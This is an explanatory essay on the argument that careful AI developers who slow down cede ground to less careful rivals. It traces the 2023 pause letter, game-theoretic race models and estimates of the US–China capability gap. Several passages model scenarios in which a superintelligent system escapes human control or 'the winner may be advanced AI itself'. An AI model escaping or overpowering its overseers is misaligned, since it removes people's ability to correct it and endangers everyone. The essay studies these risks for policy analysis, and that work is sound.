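# Does slowing down hand AI to less careful developers? The argument and the comparison with social media

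## The claim that careful developers lose by slowing down

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can respond to the risks of their work by slowing development, delaying a product or declining to build it. Opponents often reply that if the developers who worry about the risks hold back, those who worry less will take the lead, and everyone will be less safe. Investors, company executives, AI researchers and a US president have all made versions of this argument, though not always about the same rivals or in support of the same policy.

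### The 2023 letter and Ackman's reply

The argument reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A year later Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the number of signatures at more than 30,000.

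Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager, objected on Twitter that a pause "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up", in posts collected in Fox Business' *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*. He wrote that "our enemies" were working hard on an OpenAI of their own and that he didn't think "we have a choice". He added that it would have been a mistake to delay the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and let the Nazis catch up.

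Ackman was answering a somewhat different proposal. The signatories had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. They had not asked careful developers to stop alone. Ackman's reply works only if the "enemies" would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. That may be right, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

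The organisers responded to the objection on 31 March in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). They wrote that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Whether six months is long enough to catch up depends on the lead, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. After a six-month pause, a developer that had been two years ahead would still be eighteen months ahead, but one that had been four months ahead would lose first place. Neither Ackman nor the organisers gave a figure for the lead.

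The pause did not happen. Axios reported six months later, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, that work on advanced AI was still moving ahead quickly.

By 2026 people inside the companies described their position in similar terms. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that competition presses each company, and each country, not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summarized the problem as "No single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." Unlike Ackman, the employees concluded that the US government should help prepare ways to slow everyone down. The Future of Life Institute had reasoned similarly in 2023, when it suggested that the laboratories might privately want a pause but feel unable to take one, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. The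 same premise about competition therefore supports two opposite policies, and the choice between them depends on whether a joint slowdown is possible.

### Some terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but has not been for a long time. A developer that stops improving its models can fall behind the frontier as others release more capable ones.

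Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model, so they can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

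A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by carrying on. In fishing, the usual example, a crew that stays in port leaves more fish for the others, so each crew keeps fishing, even though the fish will run out if they all do.

Unilateral restraint means slowing, withholding or giving up an activity without any assurance that rivals will do the same. Joint restraint means rivals hold back together, under an agreement or a law. Writers at the Institute for Law & AI explain the difference with a footrace in which the winner gets a prize and the loser gets a punishment. If winning and losing are the only outcomes, each runner should run as fast as possible. If the two can agree to cancel the race, neither gets the prize or the punishment, and the writers think this is obviously the best choice. A runner who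 sits down on the track while the other keeps running has not cancelled the race and will lose it.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim has three versions, which people often conflate. They differ in who the less careful actor is, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

The company version of the argument sets one developer against its commercial rivals. Executives and employees of AI companies make it, usually without naming a rival. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think a company slowing alone would risk "ceding ground to less cautious rivals". Anthropic had warned a month earlier, in *When AI builds itself*, that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors" catch up. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that competitive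 pressure by default rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk.

Some participants in the debate cite social media as an example of what happens when companies compete for users without common rules. The signatories of the 2023 letter included Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology and Jeff Orlowski-Yang, who directed the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Critics of the comparison answer that the two technologies differ too much for the history of social media to be a good guide to AI.

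In the state version the rivals are countries, and a whole country's industry may lose by slowing even if all its companies slow together. American investors, executives and officials make this argument, and the less careful actor is nearly always China. Ackman's "enemies" are part of this version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both the company version and the state version in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He wrote that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Anthropic has also stated as company policy that democracies must lead in AI. President Trump made a blunter case in September 2026, after Amodei and other executives had called for slower development. He said that whoever wins with AI wins,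 according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The company version of the argument is about how a rival builds AI, but the state version is often about how a rival would use it. Amodei's worry in that essay is that authoritarian states might subjugate democratic ones, which a state could do with thoroughly tested models. Trump's remark is about winning and does not concern precautions. Evidence about safety testing in Chinese laboratories would help to settle whether they are less careful, but it would not resolve the concern of someone who fears Chinese power.

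The misuse version of the argument contrasts law-abiding developers with criminals and anyone else who can run a model outside its maker's control. These actors don't need to build a model, because they can use published weights. Security researchers and companies with closed models have raised this danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that researchers had built a computer worm in a laboratory with an open-source AI tool. During a dispute over open-weight models in July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a statement in which Anthropic warned of models "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks". *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that no global pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source communities working on AI, or prevent hidden work.

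A national law could solve the problem between competing companies by binding every company in the country, and Amodei proposed such a law for democracies in his January essay. The law would do nothing about competition from a foreign state, so he also proposed denying autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them. That would give democracies a buffer of a few years in which to build more carefully. Neither measure could recall model weights that someone has already published.

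### The five steps of the argument

All three versions share a structure. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Position: holding back costs a developer its place.
2. Displacement: others take up what it leaves, whether users, customers or development work.
3. Carelessness: those others are less careful.
4. Harm: the world is worse off overall as a result.
5. No joint option: everyone cannot be slowed together.

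The conclusion that the careful developer should not hold back depends on all five premises. Suppose that company A is a year ahead of company B and spends six extra months testing a new model. If A's customers wait and A is still six months ahead at the end, A has kept its place and the premise about position fails. If customers leave but B has no spare computers to serve them, there is no displacement. B may take them on and run the same tests as A, but then one careful developer has replaced another. If a law requires both companies to run the tests, A does not have to choose between racing and slowing down alone.

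Harm is harder to judge, because we have to weigh the risk A removes by stopping against the risk B adds by taking over the work. Suppose A's work carries 10 units of risk, and the same work would carry 15 if B did it less carefully. If A stops and all its work moves to B, the total rises from 10 to 15. If only half moves, the total falls to 7.5. With these invented numbers, the world is worse off only if more than two-thirds of the work moves. For the argument to hold, B therefore has to take over a large share of the work, be much less careful than A, or both.

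An argument with several steps is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each step had a four-in-five chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a one-in-three chance of holding. These figures are again only an illustration, and someone who thinks every step is nearly certain will think the conclusion is likely too.

Speakers seldom state all five. Ackman asserted position, implied with "bad guys" that the rivals were worse, and assumed there was no joint option. Amodei asserted displacement in his sentence about companies, but did not say that the other companies would be less careful. In January he said explicitly that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute denied position when it replied that "six months is too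 short", and with "all key actors" it denied that there is no joint option.

Even if the argument fails, a developer may have no good reason to slow down, because a pause can be pointless for reasons unrelated to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. For Amodei, the question had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" By September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. A developer can accept some gain by a less careful rival if a delay greatly reduces the risk, but even a small gain makes the delay harmful overall if it achieves almost nothing.

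### Who counts as careful

Speakers call themselves "good" and their rivals "bad," so the labels change with the speaker. Trump described the slowdown that American executives wanted as a conspiracy that benefits China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media described the same proposal as an American strategy of containment.

Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, but others dispute this. The Fudan researchers pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it called for the option of a pause, and released two new models five days after the call. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path" by using its own top model for frontier research.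 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can set off a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts precautions because its rivals do or may, but observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. These criticisms don't establish that Anthropic takes fewer precautions than its competitors, but they are reason enough not to settle the carelessness step by relying on developers' assessments of themselves.

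"Careful" and "less careful" are more useful words if they refer to precautions and not to motives or nationality. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named several precautions that an outsider could in principle check: what safeguards a developer has against misuse and how it tests them, how carefully it trains a model, how well it can look inside the model to see what it is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by testing a model thoroughly and then releasing it despite worrying results.

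## What game theory says about slowing down alone

A careful developer that slows down without stopping can still win the race, and it has more time to make its system safe. Slowing down makes the world safer if this added safety outweighs the increased danger of a less careful rival winning.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that two developers are racing to build a very powerful AI system and that only the system that comes first matters. Let q be the chance that the less careful developer wins. Then:

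total risk = q × (risk if the less careful developer wins) + (1 − q) × (risk if the careful developer wins)

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose a win by the less careful developer carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, a win by the careful one carries 15%, and q is 0.2. The total risk is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 15% = 18%.

Now the careful developer slows down and uses the time to cut its own risk to 5%. The total risk falls to 15% if q rises to 0.4, but increases to 20% if q rises to 0.6. The break-even point is q = 0.52, so the careful developer could go from being much more likely to win than its rival to being slightly less likely, without increasing the total risk.

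The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If the delay cut the careful developer's risk only to 12%, slowing down would do harm once q passed 0.33. If the delay reduced that risk as much as before but the rival's risk were 60%, the break-even point would be about 0.35. A developer therefore needs to know how much the delay would reduce its own risk, how careless its rival is, and how much ground it would lose.

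The formula treats the rival's risk as fixed, but a rival might cut corners to exploit the opening, or hurry less because it faces less pressure. The rival might also use the careful developer's safety research. If that research halved the rival's risk to 15%, slowing would help at any value of q. The formula also counts only catastrophe, so it doesn't cover the concerns of someone who makes the state version of the argument and fears even a safe Chinese system. And it leaves out the developer that finishes second, whose system could be dangerous too.

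The formula also doesn't predict what developers will choose to do. That question belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who call AI an arms race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a simple version in which two players, A and B, can each build weapons or pass. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

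| Prisoner's dilemma | B passes | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B passes, A gets 9 by building and nothing by passing. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by passing. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both build and each loses 1, although neither would have lost anything if both had passed.

Grace then added a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10 units.

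| Trust game | B passes | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A does best by making the same choice as B. Game theorists call this a trust game, an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes: both players pass or both build. In either case, neither gains by changing course alone. Both would rather pass, but each needs to be confident that the other will.

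The tables differ only in the chance of catastrophe. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust game when that chance reaches 45%. Above 90%, a player should pass even if the other builds. Grace made up the payoffs and did not mean these thresholds as estimates.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general rule. When the other side is holding back, a player does better to hold back too if the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, it has to be above 10%, and if doom is 99 times as bad, above 1%. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the rule only covers the case where the other side is holding back.

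Even in the trust game, holding back alone is unwise, because a player who passes while the other builds gets the worst result in the table. But the trust game weakens the fifth step of the argument, the claim that there is no joint option, because two players who both want to hold back don't have to overcome a constant temptation to cheat.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued that a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust game. They reasoned that a government has a strong reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage would also give a nuclear-armed rival a reason to attack the data centres before the project finishes. Capabilities would have to improve very fast to produce such an advantage, which would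 leave little time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They concluded that both governments should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

If they are right, inspections don't have to be perfect. Each government only has to think it likely enough that the other is complying, and the worse the race would be, the less confidence it needs. In Grace's second table, for example, A should pass if it is at least 80% sure that B will pass. If the chance of catastrophe were 80% instead of 50%, A would need to be only about 13% sure.

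Katzke and Futerman also described a case in which a government builds anyway. Suppose US leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Someone who considers human extinction much worse than Chinese dominance could decide to wait given the same odds. The harm step can therefore hold for a government but fail for humanity as a whole.

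### When the winner also loses

Grace's main objection to the arms-race comparison is that somebody can win an ordinary arms race. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace wrote that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case the developer that gets there first loses along with everyone else. Grace instead compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully. But one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint, and he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

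But people act on the risk they believe in. With Grace's payoffs, a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will build no matter what anyone else does. A rival who puts the chance at 60% would prefer that both pass, but it knows the optimist will build. It then expects to lose 7 units by building and 10 by passing, so it builds too. One optimist is therefore enough to start the race, and a rival would stay out only if it thought catastrophe was more than 90% likely.

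Grace had heard a version of this from friends, who said that if the other side was going to build AI anyway, and there was some hope of surviving, it was worth racing so that the people with better values would win. Grace answered with a spreadsheet in which unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If you put all of yours into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival. Full safety is still your best choice, because making the rival's AI half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning without precautions.

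That result depends on the rival using your research, and Grace claimed only that it is far from obvious whether to speed up or slow down. Grace suggested that good information could be enough to deal with the optimists. Nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because nearly everyone knows it is a bad idea, and the same would be true of a sufficiently dangerous kind of AI if people understood the danger. Good information would help with people who are wrong about the risk and can be persuaded, but not if the risk is in fact modest or the evidence is too weak to settle the question before someone builds the AI.

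Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the bleaker conclusion that countries keep racing even when they agree that the risk is high. In the model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe. Because a catastrophe harms a country equally whether it wins or loses the race, that harm cancels out when the country compares the two.

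Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs 1 unit, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would do 20 units of damage to each country. Leaving rivals aside, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 6.25. But a country that wants to avoid coming second will deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.25. If the catastrophe would do 40 units of damage, the first threshold rises to 11.25 and the second stays at 1.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

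The result follows from the choice Tan gives the players. Each compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, at the same moment and with the same risk. The model therefore assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy instead, and that they cannot both hold back. According to Tan, the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, looked at the decision before the race begins. At that stage, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of coming first.

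Tan also put the careful developer's argument into a formula. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival sees an extra benefit in coming first, equal to the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. Tan calls this the saviour premium. In the example above, a country that trusts its own system at 80% and its rival's at 70% has a premium of 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. A country that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to hurry. If each country believes it is the safer one, both hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

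### How competition changes precautions

The argument so far assumes that each developer's level of care is fixed, but in practice a developer can cut precautions when a rival gets close. One of the earliest formal models of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about that choice. In the model, chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

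A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the balance comes at

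safety level = μ / (e × n),

with 1 as the maximum. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how widely capability varies, and so how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

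The race is usually more dangerous when the teams know more about it. With two bitter enemies again, and μ = 2 so that skill matters more, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

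Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions: public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

The paper does not cover what happens if one team takes full precautions alone, but its model gives an answer. In the earlier example, two enemies each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one of them switches to full safety, it will win only one time in eight. The total risk still falls, from 50% to about 44%, because the rival is no more reckless than the careful team had been. If the rival then reconsiders, its best choice is to raise its safety level to about 0.82, which brings the total risk down to about 12%. In this example, slowing down alone reduces the risk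 even though it makes the rival much more likely to win. A lone slowdown does harm only if the rival is, or becomes, less careful than the developer it replaces.

How near the prize seems also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. Each round of a race brings a small benefit, and a large prize comes at the end. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

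In one short race, the prize was 10,000 and the race lasted 100 rounds, so the prize was worth 100 per round, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4. Unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Suppose the chance of a setback is 60%. If we ignore the small benefits, two safe developers share the prize and average 50 per round each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one would earn 150 per round by winning the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, but it avoids a setback only 40% of the time, so it averages 60. Two unsafe developers average 30 each. Both would do better if both were safe, but then either one could raise its average from 50 to 60 by becoming unsafe while the other stayed safe.

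At that speed, the conflict exists when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe developers win and are also better off on average than safe ones would have been. Above 78%, unsafe work is so likely to fail that safe habits spread without regulation. The range in which developers are stuck with unsafe habits widens as more of them take part.

In long races, by contrast, where the prize was a million rounds away, it added almost nothing to what a developer earned per round, and safe habits spread unless setbacks were unlikely and unsafe developers were seldom caught. The position step, that holding back makes a developer lose its place, is therefore much more plausible if one decisive prize is close. A developer that expects years of ordinary business has less to fear from being slow. However, Han and colleagues measured welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so their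 finding that unsafe work is sometimes better overall doesn't account for harm to the public.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In May 2026 a group of philosophers and AI researchers published a model in which a country can choose to pause while its rival keeps going. Two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, described a race to superintelligence between a leader and a laggard. Each country either races or pauses, and four quantities determine what it does:

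- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if coming second is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The more uncertainty there is, the less a given lead guarantees victory.

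Roussel and colleagues assumed that a country has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and wins, and no chance if it pauses and wins. They based the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of control. They noted that median forecasts for human extinction are lower, around 5%.

"Pause" here means taking maximum precautions and moving more slowly. A country that pauses can still win, so this is closer to a careful slowdown than to a halt.

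The four quantities determine which of four strategic worlds the countries are in. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause because they think a catastrophe would be so bad. In "Preemption" both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears losing control. Preemption is most likely when the countries are nearly level. "Trust" is the trust game from the second table above, in which each country pauses if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

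Subversion is the situation that opponents of a lone slowdown warn about, yet here the leader chooses it out of self-interest. The model's appendix gives a formula for when that happens. A leader facing a laggard that races should pause if the cost of lost control, C, satisfies

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

In this formula, s is the chance that a racing country's system is safe (0.85), W is the winner's advantage, and P is the laggard's chance of winning if both countries do the same thing. B is the boost from racing, which equals (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty. Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, though it stood for enmity in the earlier model.

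In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard's chance P is about 0.12 and the boost B is 1.5. The formula gives 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.12 − 1, or about 1.35. If the leader thinks losing control would be at least 1.35 times as bad as winning would be good, it should pause even though the laggard is racing.

When the leader pauses, the laggard's threshold is about 3.56. It takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to make the laggard pause, because racing is its only good chance of winning. So below 1.35 both race, between 1.35 and 3.56 the leader pauses and the laggard races, and above 3.56 both pause.

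The leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but it cuts the total risk of catastrophe by more than half. Only the laggard can now cause a catastrophe, so the risk is 38% of 15%, or about 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race.

That favourable result rests partly on the assumption that both countries are equally dangerous when they race. If the laggard is more dangerous, the break-even formula shows that, with these chances of winning, the leader's pause would increase the total risk only if a win by the laggard carried a risk above about 51%. A laggard that reckless would probably also be faster, which would lower that threshold. The result also depends on the leader cutting its own risk to zero, which no known precaution can guarantee.

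The range in which Subversion occurs also depends on the other inputs. If the winner's advantage drops to 0.7, the leader's threshold falls to about 0.65 and the laggard's to about 2.2. If the uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.7 and 1.6. Either change makes it easier to get the laggard to pause as well. Roussel and colleagues added that countries act on the cost they perceive. They argued that this perceived cost has risen since 2023, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes.

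In their model, each country chooses only once, so the model can't be used to compare a short pause with a long one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower month by month. The follower starts six months behind and does safety research half as productively. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe along the way is 80%. Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presented the results as an illustration.

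If the leader stops improving its AI for 12 months and puts the computing power into safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%, so in this scenario the leader gets nearly all the benefit by acting alone. This is because the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has less left to learn as it catches up. After 12 months the follower overtakes the leader, so a longer pause is safe only if both countries join it.

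The risk depends heavily on how the leader uses the time. If it spends the 12 months serving customers and does no safety research, the risk is still 71%. Some kinds of restraint, such as a monthly limit on the leader's risk, are worse than none. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most powerful, so the less careful follower catches up at the most dangerous moment. This raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, although the same limit would make the leader safer if it had no rival. In this case, the first four steps of the argument against slowing alone hold.

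### What the models take for granted

These models disagree mainly because their assumptions differ. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a country which pauses is perfectly safe. In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because it uses its system to stop the other. If the follower instead keeps going until it finishes too, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. But if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the pause lowers the risk from 94% to 47%. Nobody has observed the end of such a race, so we have no data for choosing between these versions.

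Most of the models also treat a country as a single person with consistent aims. Roussel and colleagues pointed out that a US government faces an election every four years, and may do things to win the next one that harm the country in the long run. They also left out third countries, any option between racing and pausing, and the possibility that the loser builds superintelligence later. They expected more players to make a pause harder to sustain.

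A model can still show whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In the set-ups of Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Gan, slowing down alone makes the world safer in some cases, so the existence of a race, or even a rival's being likely to win, does not by itself mean that slowing down alone makes the world less safe. Nor does it follow that slowing down alone makes the world safer, as the monthly risk limit shows. The result depends on how much less careful the rival is, how much safety the extra time buys, whether the rival uses the careful developer's research, and how quickly it can catch up. People can try to measure how quickly today's AI companies catch up with each other, and experimenters can test whether real players behave as expected given the payoffs.

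## Estimates of how much ground a slowdown gives away

The best American AI models were several months ahead of the best Chinese ones for most of 2026. The size of the lead depends on the measure, and a single analysis from that July produced figures ranging from about six weeks to eleven months. Even an exact figure wouldn't be enough to work out how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, because a follower that copies the leader will slow down too.

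### How far ahead the best models are

To measure a lead in months, researchers score each model, usually by combining its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They then work out how long ago the leader had a model with the follower's current score.

The research group Epoch AI compares AI models with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical model to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so success on a hard test raises a score more than success on an easy one. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

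For the misuse version of the argument, the relevant follower is the best open-weight model, whichever country it comes from. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, so the closed models probably gained those 8 points faster than usual. A follower improving at the usual pace would need almost seven months to gain them.

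*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) gives a backward-looking and a forward-looking figure for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. American models had reached K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The paper also forecasts when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April. On the trend in Chinese models, they would do so about 11 months after that release, or closer to nine months if Moonshot or its Chinese competitor Z.ai kept to its own trend. A developer deciding whether to pause needs the forward-looking figure, but it is less certain than the backward-looking one because it assumes that the trends will continue.

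Those estimates use Epoch's index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely used ranking, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself, make up 58% of that index, and K3 was good at them. It was much weaker at advanced mathematics, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

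News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, also a record low. June's 6% can't be a record low on the same scale as April's 2.7%, so these analysts must have been measuring different things. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast test scores are rising.

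The Chinese models fell in one ranking in the autumn, largely because the tests changed. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added practical software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions to its ranking's tests. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models leading again?"), reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then ranked 12th with a score of 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi had ranked fourth under the old tests. Qi, who runs an AI business, thought the new tests might have exposed a gap that the old ones missed. If so, some of the very small gaps reported earlier in the year were underestimates.

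American companies are much closer to each other. The best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 62 in the ranking Qi described, three points behind Anthropic's. In the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI released their leading models 30 days apart. An American company that stopped alone for three months would probably lose first place to another American company before any Chinese company caught up. This makes the position step stronger in the company version of the argument than in the state version.

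Public scores also leave out models that companies are using but haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its limited release. If American companies keep their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, their real lead is longer than public scores indicate. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that more thorough safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month.

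The American lead in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. The gap may be growing. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet this advantage has produced a lead of only a few months in finished models.

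### Why a follower may slow down too

One possible explanation is that the follower learns from the leader. It can read the leader's published research, build on any weights the leader publishes and hire people who have worked there. It can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

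tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divided the sources of Chinese capabilities into two groups. China's own chips, talent and data make up the first. The second comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models to speed up research. They argued that for anyone considering a slowdown, the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

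Suppose two developers normally progress at the same rate, and the leader is six months ahead. If the leader stops improving its models for three months and the follower keeps its speed, the lead falls to three months.

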